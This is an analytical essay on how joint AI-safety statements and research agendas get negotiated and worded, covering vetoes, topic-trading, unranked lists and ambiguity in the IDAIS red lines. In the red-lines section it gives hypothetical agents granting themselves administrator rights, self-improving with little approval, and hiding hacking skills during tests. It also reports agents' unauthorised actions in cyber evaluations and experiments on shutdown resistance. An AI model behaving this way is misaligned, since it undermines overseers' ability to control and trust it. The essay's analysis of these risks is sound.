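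Their point about what happens if talks fail is more useful for joint statements. Often an earlier agreement stays in force, and unanimity then protects that agreement whether it is strict or weak. Underdal's law assumes instead that each party goes its own way. The least ambitious program at a European Union conference in 1996–97 came from a group of governments led by Britain, which wanted to limit the powers of the European Court of Justice. It failed because changing the treaties required unanimity, so other governments could veto it.

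The same thing can happen when scientists revise a joint text. Suppose the seven drafters have already published a rule at strictness 5 and need unanimity to replace it. The drafter who wants 2 will block anything stricter, the one who wants 9 will block anything weaker, and the rule stays at 5. This may help explain why the licensing proposal survived unchanged between the two versions of the paper by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues. Once 24 people had publicly signed it, a co-author with second thoughts would have had to persuade the others to remove it. The veto doesn't explain why several other recommendations became stronger.

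A weak first statement, however, can make it harder to agree on a strong second one. Suppose rules are measured on a scale of strength, with no rule at 0. A drafter who wants a rule at 2 would accept anything up to 4 if no rule existed. Once a rule at 1 is published, the same drafter will accept nothing above 3, because they prefer the existing rule to anything above that.

Hovi and Sprinz also showed that the result can depend on the order in which a group considers proposals. Suppose the seven drafters have no published rule, consider two texts, at 2 and at 3, and cannot return to one they have rejected. The group will then adopt whichever text it considers last. If the text at 3 comes first, the most reluctant drafter can reject it, knowing that the others will accept 2 over nothing. If the order is reversed, the others can reject 2, knowing that the most reluctant drafter will accept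 3 over nothing. In a real meeting people do return to wording they have rejected, at least until time runs out, so proposing changes in the last hour probably helps.

A veto also matters only if its holder is willing to use it. In the 1980s Britain was the least ambitious country in European negotiations over pollution from large power plants and other combustion plants. Its partners compensated the countries that had sided with it, and once Britain was alone it gave way, although the unanimity rule still allowed it to refuse. A scientist who is the last to object to a sentence at the end of a long meeting has the same formal power but may be less willing to use it.

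### Whose absence would spoil the statement

Underdal's law fits states better than scientists because states are harder to replace. A country that stays out of a fisheries agreement keeps catching fish, so its refusal damages the agreement. If a scientist refuses to sign a statement, the organisers can publish it without that person's name and leave its recommendations to governments unchanged.

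In the seven-drafter example, the others can have a text at strictness 4 with seven names or a text at 6 with six. Drafters who want 6 or more will give up those two points only if the most reluctant drafter's name adds more to the statement than the lost strictness takes away. The name of a twentieth professor from a well-represented country probably doesn't add that much.

Some signatories of the IDAIS statements were harder to replace than others. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Tegmark as a signatory of only the first statement, and Dawn Song of Berkeley as a signatory of the first three but not of Shanghai. They may have been busy or uninvited, and nothing suggests that either refused, but the series continued without them. Fu Ying, who signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, would have been much harder to replace, because very few former senior Chinese diplomats take part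 in public discussions of AI safety. If she had objected to a clause, the others would have had good reason to listen, though there is no public sign that she did.

Signatories who are individually replaceable can still have a veto as a group. An IDAIS statement could easily lose one of its Chinese signatories, but if all of them refused to sign over the same sentence, it would no longer represent a joint Chinese and Western position. Company employees have the same collective veto over a statement meant to show that industry agrees.

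A report can also go ahead without a particular government's backing. Bengio has said that the United States commented on earlier versions of the 2026 International AI Safety Report but declined to back the final one. The report came out anyway. Because the chair had discretion over the text, the report could lose a prominent supporter without that supporter gaining control of the content.

Underdal's other assumptions fit scientists even less well. States in his model judge a text only by its consequences, but a researcher may refuse to sign a helpful sentence because it is slightly false. Researchers also refuse texts for being too weak, which the seven-drafter example leaves out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher who thinks that superintelligence would very probably kill everyone, did not sign the 2023 pause letter because he thought it asked for far too little. Suppose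 the drafter who wants 9 also rejects anything below 5, believing that a weak statement would reassure people, while the most reluctant drafter still accepts nothing above 4. No text can then satisfy all seven, and the organisers have to decide which of the two to lose.

### Employers, famous colleagues and deadlines

Some of the pressure on a signatory comes from people who take no part in the drafting. Geoffrey Hinton was still working at Google when the pause letter appeared, and he didn't sign it. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* reports that he did not want to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had resigned. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* reports that he gave CNN a different explanation: he didn't think the United States should stop its progress while other countries, such as China, carried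 on. Both explanations may well be true, but an outsider who had heard only one would have misjudged what it would take to get him to sign. Softer wording about companies might have dealt with the first objection, but the second was to the letter's main demand.

In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* (Tegmark, 2025), Tegmark wrote that somebody at one of the top AI companies had told him he would sign the 2025 statement calling for holding off on building superintelligence if he weren't afraid of the professional consequences. Tegmark invited employees in that position to send him a promise to sign if five or ten others from their company did, or whatever number made them comfortable. Such promises help when several colleagues are each waiting for someone else to go first, but not if the company would mind ten signatures as much as one.

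Tegmark also offered the statement to the chief executives of all the leading American AI developers, and none signed. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023. Tegmark treated their absence in 2025 as useful because it showed the public who favoured racing to superintelligence. An organiser who is willing to lose the most reluctant signatories does not need to weaken the text for them.

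Deference to famous colleagues has the opposite effect of a veto, because it leads people to accept clauses they would otherwise have questioned. The evidence for this is thin, and no signatory seems to have said publicly that they kept quiet out of deference. One commenter under *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* had been privately circulating a different statement on the subject, and believed that its organisers had secured some of the major signatories before it reached him. Anybody who sees a text at that stage can guess that it is too late to object to the wording, and may assume that people like Bengio have already thought about it.

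Some signatories say they signed a text they would have written differently. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supported the 2025 superintelligence statement on that basis. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Soares wanted to avoid "the narcissism of small differences", and Mowshowitz says he felt the same way. This attitude makes people more likely to accept a shared text, which raises p in the unanimity arithmetic, even if nobody changes their mind about the subject.

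None of the participants in these meetings appears to have described accepting a sentence because they were tired and the deadline was near. The three-day schedule in London left the signatories little time, but it doesn't show how they used it. A campaign without a closing session can take longer than expected. Some of the people behind the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter published in September 2025, thought they could finish it ten days after the Paris summit that February.

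### Reports from people who refused and people who asked

First-hand accounts of someone getting a clause changed by threatening not to sign are very hard to find, and there seem to be none from IDAIS meetings. One reason is the Chatham House Rule. Another is that a participant who won a concession and then signed has little to gain from revealing that the text used to be stronger. Most public accounts therefore concern open letters, where refusing to sign is easier to talk about.

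Demis Hassabis refused to sign the pause letter because he thought a six-month moratorium wouldn't work unless the whole world, including China, took part. Two months later, after long thought, he signed the extinction statement, although he would have liked an extra sentence about the benefits of AI. He said he signed because it was important for credible people to oppose the idea that there was no risk at all. The seven-drafter model predicts this choice for someone who finds a text imperfect but better than nothing. His choice also shows that even someone in his position can want a change without insisting on it.

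The organisers of the statement on banning superintelligence collected reasons from people who agreed with a ban but declined to sign. Few of these reasons were that the statement was too weak or too strict. Some people found a term ambiguous. Others would not support a "permanent" ban, although the statement didn't use the word, or wanted it to say how a ban could end. Several wanted it to mention their own concern, and some did not want to put themselves forward or doubted that they were expert enough. The organisers answered most of these objections by urging people to sign anyway and publish their caveats separately, but conceded that people have good reason not to sign if a sentence misstates their views.

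No rewording could have satisfied all these people, since the public would not remember a sentence that included an exit clause and everyone's preferred concern. A commenter suggested that, before writing anything, the organisers ask the most important researchers what they would sign. This would probably produce fewer refusals, but it would also leave no record of the veto, because the organisers would already know which clauses to leave out.

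The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments to agree on prohibitions for the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI. Its more than 300 prominent signatories include 11 former heads of state and ministers. When it came out, readers were disappointed that it didn't mention extinction. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety, which initiated the letter, replied in *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates* (Segerie, 2025) that his team had hesitated for a long time before deliberately building the message around losing "meaningful human control" instead. A focus on extinction, he wrote, "would have prevented most of the heads of state and organizations from signing".

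Critics also asked why a letter calling for red lines didn't name any. Segerie wrote that including a specific one would probably have been "suicidal for the whole project". But he added that the core team was too unsure how to word the lines, and he thought some of the versions they considered would have done more harm than good.

Segerie's first-hand account is the clearest so far of organisers shaping a text on AI risk around people who might not sign, but it is partly a forecast of who would have refused. He mentions feedback from early signatories but doesn't describe sending politicians two versions and counting who accepted each. He was also defending the letter to readers who wanted it to be stronger. His account mixes the need for agreement with ordinary editorial judgement, and a single author with the same doubts about wording might well have left out the specific lines too. The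 missing word "extinction" is better evidence of dilution, although advisers had also told the team that loss of control was a more concrete idea for policymakers and the public.

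## Long lists without ranking

Segerie's team kept politicians' support by omitting a word. Drafters can also gain support by including what each person wants. This works especially well for a list of research topics, because a researcher loses little if other people's preferred topics are listed too.

### Intersection and union

Suppose three researchers each name three priorities. All of them name tests of whether AI can hack computers. The first adds watermarks for AI-generated images and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The second adds watermarks and the effects of chatbots on mental health. The third adds mathematical proofs of safety and the monitoring of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The intersection of the lists, meaning the topics that everyone named, contains only the hacking tests. The union, meaning the topics that at least one person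 named, contains all six.

The lowest common denominator is an intersection, since it contains only what every necessary signatory accepts. As a group grows, the intersection shrinks, while the union, which contains every topic that at least one member names, expands. If each of n people independently names a topic with probability p, the chance that at least one of them names it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When 25 people each pick about 20 topics out of 100 at random, the intersection is almost certainly empty and the union contains 99.6 topics on average. Real experts agree more than this, but a large group still has a short intersection and a long union.

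Including everyone's items dilutes a list of spending priorities because each addition gives a funder another way to comply, so the list rules out less. It does not dilute a list of demands, where each addition requires more of the reader.

### Trading topics

In vote trading, or logrolling, people support each other's proposals in return for support for their own. Suppose three drafters each want to add a favourite topic to a list. Each topic gives its proposer 5 points and takes 1 point from each of the other two, because it draws attention away from the rest of the list. If the drafters voted on one topic at a time, they would reject each by two votes to one. But they would all accept adding all three, because each drafter would gain 5 points and lose only 2.

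The same trade can leave everyone worse off. If each drafter gains 5 points from a favourite topic but loses 3 for each unwanted one, adding all three topics leaves each drafter with 5 − 3 − 3 = −1, and they would reject the package if they saw it as a whole. But when a draft is circulated, each person comments separately, and asking for a favourite topic gains that person 5 points whatever the others do. If all three ask and the writers agree each time, the drafters end up, without making any deal, with a list that they all like less than the original.

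Ranking topics causes conflicts that adding topics avoids, because only one topic can come first. To rank 13 topics fully, a group has to decide which topic matters more in each of 78 pairs. Sometimes the group has no consistent ranking even though each member does. Suppose one researcher ranks evaluations first, interpretability second and monitoring third. Another ranks interpretability first, then monitoring, then evaluations, and the last ranks monitoring first, then evaluations, then interpretability. Whichever topic they put first, two of the three would prefer the same alternative.

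### The 2025 Singapore Consensus

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is fairly open about how its entries were chosen, which long lists rarely are. It says it "attempted to be inclusive of both terminology and research topic suggestions" from academia, industry and civil society.

They treated definitions similarly. Because researchers use the same words in incompatible ways, the writers provided a glossary of their own usage and made "no claims whatsoever" that their definitions were better than others. This sensibly avoids a long argument about what counts as artificial general intelligence, but it settles less about alignment, a common name for much of the field. The writers pointed out that a popular definition covers an AI system's goals, values and behaviour, but that in practice researchers work mostly on behaviour, since they don't know what goals or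 values today's systems have, if any. The glossary entry combines the definition and the practice by listing goals, values and behaviour, with the emphasis on behaviour mentioned in brackets.

The writers were much stricter about which subjects to cover than about what to list within them. They excluded policy research and research that only makes AI more powerful. Leaving out a subject as divisive as policy helps limit the list to subjects everyone accepts. Within the remaining technical subjects, they seem to have included almost everything any of them proposed.

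The result has three broad areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. These contain 13 numbered sections and 17 subsections. The topics range from watermarks and users' mental health to whether a self-improving AI would keep its original goals. They follow the life of an AI system, from assessment and design to monitoring, and are not ranked by importance, cost or urgency.

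The writers did comment on how well methods work. For example, they noted that people can undo some protections against tampering with a few dozen steps of further training. But they usually followed such remarks with suggestions for future work, treating a method's weakness as a reason to study it.

Disagreement about the size of a risk can also produce an agreed research topic. The statement quoted the International AI Safety Report on loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. Some experts considered this implausible within the next several years, while others considered it likely. The statement concluded that researchers needed better ways to assess the risk. Both groups can support this work because each can expect the results to prove it right.

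Several committee members' own ideas also appear. They include Bengio's "Scientist AI", which would check the actions of other AI systems, and Russell's "assistance games", in which an AI has to work out what its user wants. Tegmark and his MIT colleagues contributed a way to estimate how reliably weaker AI systems can oversee stronger ones. Vote trading would produce this pattern, but the pattern is weak evidence of it, because the organisers chose these people for their prominence in the field and a single author surveying it would probably have included much of the same work.

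### Areas of mutual interest

The writers did single out some topics as "areas of mutual interest", where competing companies or countries lose little by sharing results and all gain from having them. Their model was aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for sales but cooperate on safety information. In AI, their examples included thresholds for unacceptable risk, records of serious incidents, and warnings that a new system could help criminals. They added that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a system, as opposed to testing for them, might be too sensitive to share.

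The "mutual interest" label is based on how easily rivals can cooperate on a topic, which may have little to do with how much harm the research would prevent. A training method that made models both safer and more useful could be extremely valuable, but the company that discovered it would have a commercial reason to keep it secret. The writers also said they had not marked every area of mutual interest, so a funder cannot use the label to shorten the list.

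### What changed in 2026

The second edition, which the Singapore AI Safety Institute published in July 2026, again has 13 numbered sections, now in four broad areas. The new fourth area is societal resilience, which means preparing society for AI failures and misuse that are not prevented. It had only one paragraph in the 2025 edition. The writers moved monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem into the new chapter from the chapter on control, and added material on responding to incidents and on institutions for AI agents. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

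The Consensus still excludes policy research and is, in its own words, "not a policy document". But the writers added a four-page note that sorts the research into seven policy areas, including cyber misuse, child safety and loss of control. For each area, they list the research directions that "experts judge most urgent". The seven lists contain 35 entries, with some overlap, and five more apply to every area. With so many directions labelled most urgent, a funder can't tell where to start.

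The executive summary comes closer to a ranking by naming three priorities as critical: preventing and withstanding misuse, improving the safety of open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify), and finding ways to test and control AI that resists oversight. These categories are broad. The first alone covers cyberattacks, sexual deepfakes and biological weapons, and the summary refers readers to three of the four main chapters for the relevant research.

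The writers also removed passages devoted to some topics, including corrigibility (designing AI systems to accept correction or shutdown) and related theory about how ideal agents would behave. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has long worked on this subject. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, contributed in 2025, but nobody from the institute did in 2026. Tan Zhi Xuan of the National University of Singapore joined the contributors in 2026, and a new section on interactions between AI agents cites her work. The change in contributors may have influenced what was included, as the vote-trading model predicts. But companies had also begun to use groups of agents much more widely, which is a good reason to add that section whoever contributed.

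### Blunter claims about present risks

The 2026 writers described several dangers more starkly.

| Subject | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in safety research | It "does not fully cover all risks" | It "does not adequately cover some severe risks" |
| Biological attacks | Some companies have tested whether AI helps people plan them | A major AI-enabled attack "may be possible within months or years" |
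| Chatbots that flatter users | They can learn to pander to a user's opinions | Such behaviour has led to psychosis and even suicide |
| Loss of control | Current AI is not capable enough, and experts disagree about the coming years | Current AI is still not capable enough, but there are "credible fears" of AI spreading online like an invasive species |

New evidence probably explains most of the stronger claims in the Singapore AI Safety Institute edition, which ties many of them to events since the first edition. Several developers had reported that their tests no longer ruled out a high risk of biological misuse. Anthropic had described how attackers used its model for a largely automated series of cyberattacks. In a large competition, participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems. A single author who had seen this evidence would surely have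 made stronger claims too.

The change on loss of control is harder to explain this way. The 2026 edition cites new experiments, including some on AI systems that copy themselves or resist shutdown. But it also drops the passage on how widely experts disagree, without giving evidence that their views have moved closer together. Someone who reads only this edition could easily assume that experts agree about this risk more than they do.

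Three of the five writing coordinators from 2025, Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Vanessa Wilfred, stayed on the writing team, while Tegmark and Lee Wan Sie moved to the Steering Committee. Casper, now one of three lead writers, studies open-weight models, and the new section on them cites his work six times. This suggests that lead writers have some influence over which topics get space. But the section might have been included anyway, because the writers estimated that the best open-weight models were only 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones.

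The need for agreement may also have weakened the 2026 text less than the 2025 one, but this is difficult to test without the drafts. Ranking and policy probably divide contributors most, so they are the best places to look. On ranking, the 2026 text goes no further than its three critical priorities. It is bolder on policy, stating that many recent incidents were preventable with existing methods, that market incentives had not been enough to prevent some of them, and that a lack of research might not be the main obstacle to managing risk. This is pointed criticism of AI companies, given that the head of the leading developers' industry body sat on the Steering Committee. Contributors do not have to endorse every line, which may have made the criticism easier to include.

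### Whether an unranked list is useful

In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, officials from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority argued that the 2025 Consensus was "not merely a list of ideas". They described it as a shared research roadmap and a common language for international collaboration, to be revised as technology changed. Their agency had helped to write it, so they were not neutral, but the argument is reasonable. A government setting up a safety institute needs to know what research exists before it can choose which to pursue. Staff at two rival companies may also find it easier to get permission to discuss incident records if colleagues from both firms contributed to a document recommending it.

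There is also a case against a single ranking, because the best project for a university that cannot look inside the most advanced models may be a poor choice for a government laboratory that can. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* does set one priority, which is to put safety research ahead of work that only makes AI more powerful. The organisers may have meant this when they wrote, on their page for the document, that research areas should be "broadly agreed to be valuable, and prioritised".

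The list is much less useful to someone who has already decided to fund safety research. If they can afford only three topics, the 2025 edition gives no reason to choose any three over the rest. A company could spend its whole safety budget on reducing chatbots' factual errors, which its customers want anyway, and follow the list as closely as a company that spent its budget on controlling AI that resists oversight.

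Experts can rank research topics without agreeing on a text. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, noted that earlier overviews, including the Singapore Consensus, had not tried to rank research directions explicitly. They invited 515 researchers to rate topics from a list of 105, and 53 did, rating about five topics each on average. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how far solving a problem would reduce the risk of severe harm (importance) and whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress (tractability). O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each topic's average importance by its average tractability to get a score out of 25. A topic can therefore rank highly even if some respondents rate it low, and being on the list does not make it a priority.

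The top score, 21.25, went to research on how AI abilities emerge as models grow. But only three people rated its importance, all giving it a 5, and only four rated its tractability. If a fourth person had rated its importance a 3, the score would have fallen to about 19.1, level with fifth place. The order also depends on the $10 million budget specified in the question. Eight topics, several in computer security, scored highly on importance but not on what that sum could achieve. O'Brien and colleagues advised readers to treat the results as directional.

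More than 100 people took part in each Singapore meeting, about twice as many as answered this survey. The organisers could have asked them to rate the topics privately and published the average and spread of the ratings for each topic. Neither edition includes such a poll, although the 2026 edition acknowledges in its conclusion that "not all contributors agree on how to best prioritize" the research.

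## Wording that signatories can read differently

Drafters can avoid an argument by choosing a word that each side understands differently. This is much harder for readers to notice than a list of research topics that contributors have left unranked.

Strategic ambiguity is wording kept open so that people who disagree can each accept it on their own reading. Suppose a group of scientists agrees that developers must submit their models to "an independent audit". Two of them sign without conceding anything, though one has in mind auditors from outside the company and the other, who works for a developer, is thinking of an in-house team that doesn't report to the engineers.

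Wording can be general without being ambiguous, covering many cases but applying clearly to each. For example, a rule that developers must register every model applies to thousands of models, and anyone can check whether a particular one is on the register. Futurism called the 2024 Venice statement "relatively vague" about the exact risks and how they might come about, which is mostly a complaint about generality.

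A vague word has clear cases and borderline ones. People who disagree about where "large" models begin still agree about the largest and the smallest, and they can usually agree that a model in between is hard to place. Ambiguity causes disagreement about ordinary cases too. Stated uncertainty concerns the world rather than the meaning of words. Scientists who write that AI "may" escape human control could all mean the same thing and be equally unsure whether it will.

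### A test for open wording

A reader can find open wording by describing a case and asking whether two signatories could judge it differently while both relying on the text. If a company leaves its audits to an in-house team, the two scientists above will disagree about whether it has complied, and each can cite the word "independent" in support.

The description of a test case has to settle the facts first, because signatories may also disagree about what a model can do, and better wording wouldn't end that dispute. The case should be fairly ordinary, since almost any rule is hard to apply to a strange enough example.

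The verdicts below are plausible readings, since outsiders have to guess how signatories would answer. The test also can't show whether the ambiguity was deliberate. A drafter who never thought of the case may write the same words as one who left them open to keep a colleague's signature, and only drafts or testimony could show which happened.

### Agreeing on words and agreeing on cases

Eisenberg, an American communication scholar, made the best-known case for ambiguity in a 1984 article on organisations. He argued that clarity is a poor standard for judging how well people communicate, because being understood is usually only one of their goals. He wrote that ambiguity promotes "unified diversity", in which people use the same words but continue to interpret them differently. The Uncertainty Project, a newsletter, quotes him as saying that ambiguity can "foster agreement on abstractions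 without limiting specific interpretations".

Eisenberg also thought that ambiguity makes change easier and "preserves privileged positions". People who already trust a speaker tend to interpret an unclear sentence in the speaker's favour, and the speaker can later deny having meant an awkward interpretation. This deniability is useful to an executive, and presumably to a scientist whose government dislikes a statement.

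Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, recommended that people divided by an abstraction move to something more particular. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes agreements in which people accept the same conclusion for different reasons. Judges who disagree about the purpose of punishment can still agree that a particular sentence was too long. They settle the result on fairly narrow grounds and leave out the deeper theory. Sunstein's Tanner lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, open with a similar observation by John Stuart Mill, who thought that people with different ultimate standards often agree on secondary ends.

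The London statement of 2026 called for "comprehensive and mandatory" screening of nucleic acid synthesis, which means that companies making DNA to order would check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous pathogen. One signatory may fear a pandemic that AI helped to design, while another may worry about terrorists who don't use AI at all. Both would say that a country has fallen short if it lets companies ship unscreened DNA, so they agree on what the wording requires even though their reasons differ.

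The choice of subject in London may have worked the same way. The signatories addressed only attacks by non-state actors. Chinese and American scientists could easily disagree about which governments hack whom, but they don't need to settle that to agree that a criminal gang should not be able to shut down a hospital.

Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, counted abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech" as crucial to writing a constitution, because people can adopt them without agreeing on what they protect. Living under the constitution then depends on agreements about particular doctrines and practices. A joint statement on AI can work the same way, provided that somebody later decides what its abstract phrases mean in particular cases, as judges do for a constitution.

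### What open wording buys and costs

The main argument for ambiguity is that it lets people start cooperating early. When the IDAIS scientists first met in October 2023, they called for red lines without naming any. Five months later, in Beijing, they named five. If they had insisted on exact definitions at the first meeting, they might have published nothing and had no reason to meet again. Open-ended wording can also still apply after the technology changes.

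Ambiguous wording causes problems when someone has to apply it. The dispute that the drafters avoided comes up again, when money or safety is at stake and the drafters are no longer meeting. Whoever applies the wording first will probably decide how to read it, and for a rule about AI models that is often the developer. Meanwhile, outside readers may have assumed that the signatories agreed on a point they never settled.

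Some studies of organisations treat ambiguity as an obstacle to collective action, while others treat it as a resource (Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw, 2010). *The Burden of Ambiguity* (2018), a case study of a cooperative, found both effects. Ambiguous job descriptions left key positions unable to function and led to a crisis, but ambiguous bylaws let the members reinterpret the cooperative's goals and make the changes it needed to become solvent.

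This is only one cooperative, but it shows the difference between bylaws, which set out what an organisation is for, and a job description, which specifies what a person should do. A red line is closer to a job description, because its purpose is to make a particular person stop.

### The Beijing red lines, one by one

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do or be able to do. The wording of each includes at least one qualifier that matters a great deal in 2026.

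**Autonomous replication or improvement.** The signatories ruled out systems able to copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance", including by creating new AI systems with similar or greater abilities.

AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs. Suppose an engineer approves a research plan, then reads weekly summaries for a month while AI agents write the code, run the experiments and train a more capable successor. One signatory could say that the agents crossed the line, because a person approved the project but none of the individual improvements, and nobody helped make them. Another could say that the approval was explicit and that the company assisted by supplying chips, electricity and money.

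In March 2024 the question was less pressing because engineers still did most of this work themselves. Human assistance has since shrunk gradually, so there may never be a day when everyone can see that a lab has crossed the line.

Signatories can also read the words "able to" differently. If a model has the skill to copy its own files but the company's security blocks its access to them, one signatory may consider it able to copy them because it has the skill, while another may consider it unable to because of the security.

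**Power seeking.** The rule is that no system should take actions to "unduly increase its power and influence", but signatories can disagree about what is undue. A company might ask an agent to repair a slow website, and the agent, lacking the necessary permissions, might give itself administrator rights. A signatory who thinks permission has to come from a person would call this undue, while one who thinks an agent may do what its task requires would not.

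Without the word "unduly", the clause would forbid an agent to accept a password. But "unduly" means little more than "beyond what is right", and the rule was supposed to define that limit. A single author might well have used the word too, since nobody has a good general definition of how much power an AI agent should have.

**Assisting weapon development.** The signatories agreed that AI systems should not "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction" or help them violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. They gave no baseline for "substantially" and didn't specify whether "actors" meant novices or experts.

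Stuart Russell, who signed in Beijing, and eight colleagues later conceded in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) that a ban on advising about such weapons is hard to define clearly, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge.

Tsinghua University's copy of the London statement reports controlled studies in which AI gave "substantial virology uplift in protocol generation over Internet access alone". A signatory of both statements could conclude that AI has already crossed the Beijing red line, since the adjective is the same and the internet is a reasonable baseline. Another could reply that writing laboratory instructions is not designing a weapon. That reply is harder to defend because the London signatories also wrote that AI outperforms PhD-level experts on tasks relevant to designing pathogens. However, they didn't mention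 the red line.

**Cyberattacks.** The signatories ruled out systems able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) describes a case that tests this wording. In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on models from Anthropic and OpenAI during controlled cyber evaluations, with no known harm.

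If the clause requires harm to occur, the agents did not violate it. But the clause forbids the ability to cause serious losses, which an agent can have without having caused any. Signatories could also disagree about whether the agents acted "autonomously", because people had set up the evaluations but the agents went beyond what those people had authorised.

Russell and his colleagues used plainer wording in their World Economic Forum piece: "No breaking into computer systems." They set no minimum level of harm, so any of the 19 actions that involved a break-in would count. Perhaps they could be blunter because they stressed that listing a red line did not mean they wanted it in regulations.

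Under the deception red line, no system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other red lines. Suppose a model hides its hacking skills whenever it recognises a hacking test, but its designers learn the truth from other evidence. The model deceives consistently in the tests that matter most, yet its designers do not consistently misunderstand it, so signatories could disagree about whether it crosses the line.

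Each qualifier in the signed text still has a legitimate use, because it excludes harmless cases. The organisers' press notice, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), omits the qualifiers. It describes a proposed ban on developing any AI that could copy or improve itself, seek power or deceive its makers, or that helps people to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Read literally, this rules out ordinary coding assistants, since hackers can use them too.

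The signatories also knew that the work was unfinished, since they called for methods to "operationalize" the red lines before there was "a meaningful risk" of a system crossing them. That call makes deliberate concealment less likely. But two signatories could disagree about whether such a risk already exists. Toby Ord's report of "remarkable agreement" on the red lines is believable, but the agreement was on wording that nobody had yet had to apply.

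### From Oxford to London

The five IDAIS statements do not become steadily sharper or looser. Different parts of the rule come into focus at different meetings.

| Statement | The limit | Who judges or checks | What the limit triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | "Clear red lines", which the signatories left undefined | Regulators | Immediate shutdown of the system and all its copies |
| Beijing, 2024 | Five named red lines | Nobody named for individual systems | No specific penalty for the system |
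| Venice, 2024 | Red lines "such as" Beijing's, plus early-warning thresholds | National authorities and the scientific community | Stricter safety requirements above the thresholds |
| Shanghai, 2025 | "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for AI's actions | An international body to coordinate verification | No specific penalty in the organisers' summary |
| London, 2026 | Thresholds for cyber capabilities, still to be set | Governments and developers jointly set them | Testing and a delayed release |

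At the Oxford meeting, the signatories called for a drastic consequence, shutdown, but did not say what would trigger it. In Beijing they named the offences but dropped the shutdown clause, asking instead that a country's access to global markets depend on its regulations meeting global standards. A government that wanted a usable rule would have had to combine the two texts.

The Venice statement made a practical improvement by adding early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model may cross a red line or come close to it. Developers would have to take extra precautions at these levels, before anyone needed to decide exactly where the line was. But the signatories didn't set the levels, and they asked for "further scientific consensus on risks and red lines", which reopened the list they had agreed in March.

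The verbs in these statements vary in strength. IDAIS's Venice text says states "should mandate" regular testing and outside audits, but only that they "could require" independent experts to approve a developer's safety case. It says the international community "should consider" setting up three processes, including emergency agreements and research funds, so a government could consider all three, reject them, and still have followed the recommendation.

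The Shanghai signatories moved from red lines for abilities to red lines for actions that AI must never take, according to IDAIS's summary of the meeting. This would end the argument about "able to", because a model that could copy itself but never has would be permitted. It would also be less demanding for developers, and a regulator who has to wait for a model to act may learn of the danger too late.

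The word "verifiable" probably matters more. A rule that depends on "unduly" could hardly be verified, since two inspectors with the same evidence might reach opposite conclusions. Russell attended the Shanghai meeting. A few months earlier, he and his co-authors had asked for red lines that were "well-defined and measurable".

Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the Shanghai statement, points out another change in its *Special Edition* (2025). Earlier statements placed the risks largely in the future, but the Shanghai signatories wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts. This was riskier to sign than a warning about the coming decades, because evidence can immediately contradict a claim about today's systems.

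The London signatories went further and didn't use the term "red lines" at all. They forecast that non-state actors with "minimal capacity" would gain "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities" within a year. The deadline is clear, but the other terms are less so. If a teenager with a rented model shuts down a hospital in early 2027, one signatory can call the forecast correct, because the statement lists hospital shutdowns among the attacks that once required well-resourced actors. Another can object that criminal gangs were already shutting down hospitals before they had AI, so the capability was never state-level.

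### Two versions of the Venice text

The Beijing signatories repeated the demand for one-third of research budgets that is missing from the official Venice text. But the figure does appear in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* (Gardels, 2024), which printed what Gardels described as the three Venice recommendations in full. In that version, the proposed research funds should eventually reach "a third of AI research and development".

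The two versions also define a safety case differently. The official one requires "a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community" that a system's design is safe. The version Gardels printed calls for developers to show a low probability of harm "in a transparent, explainable manner". A calculation that only a few specialists can follow might meet the official definition if it convinced other scientists, but fail to meet the other one.

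It is unclear which version came first, but Gardels may well have had an earlier draft, because he edits the magazine *Noema* and co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which helped to host the meeting. If so, this is a rare visible case of a number being removed from an IDAIS text before the final version. The same revision would have made the safety case more demanding by adding the word "quantitative". We would still not know who removed the number, or whether they thought it too high, too hard to measure or unsupported.

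### The London statement in English and Chinese

Two signatories can also disagree about what a statement says because they read it in different languages. The English and Chinese texts of the London statement on Tsinghua University's page differ in several places. The Chinese column below gives literal translations.

| Subject | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Non-state actors | "Individuals, criminal groups, and other non-governmental entities", with the intent and capacity to misuse AI | Actors without a government's authorisation, either organised groups or individuals, with ideological, economic or other motives |
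| What they have | "Minimal capacity" | Extremely limited resources |
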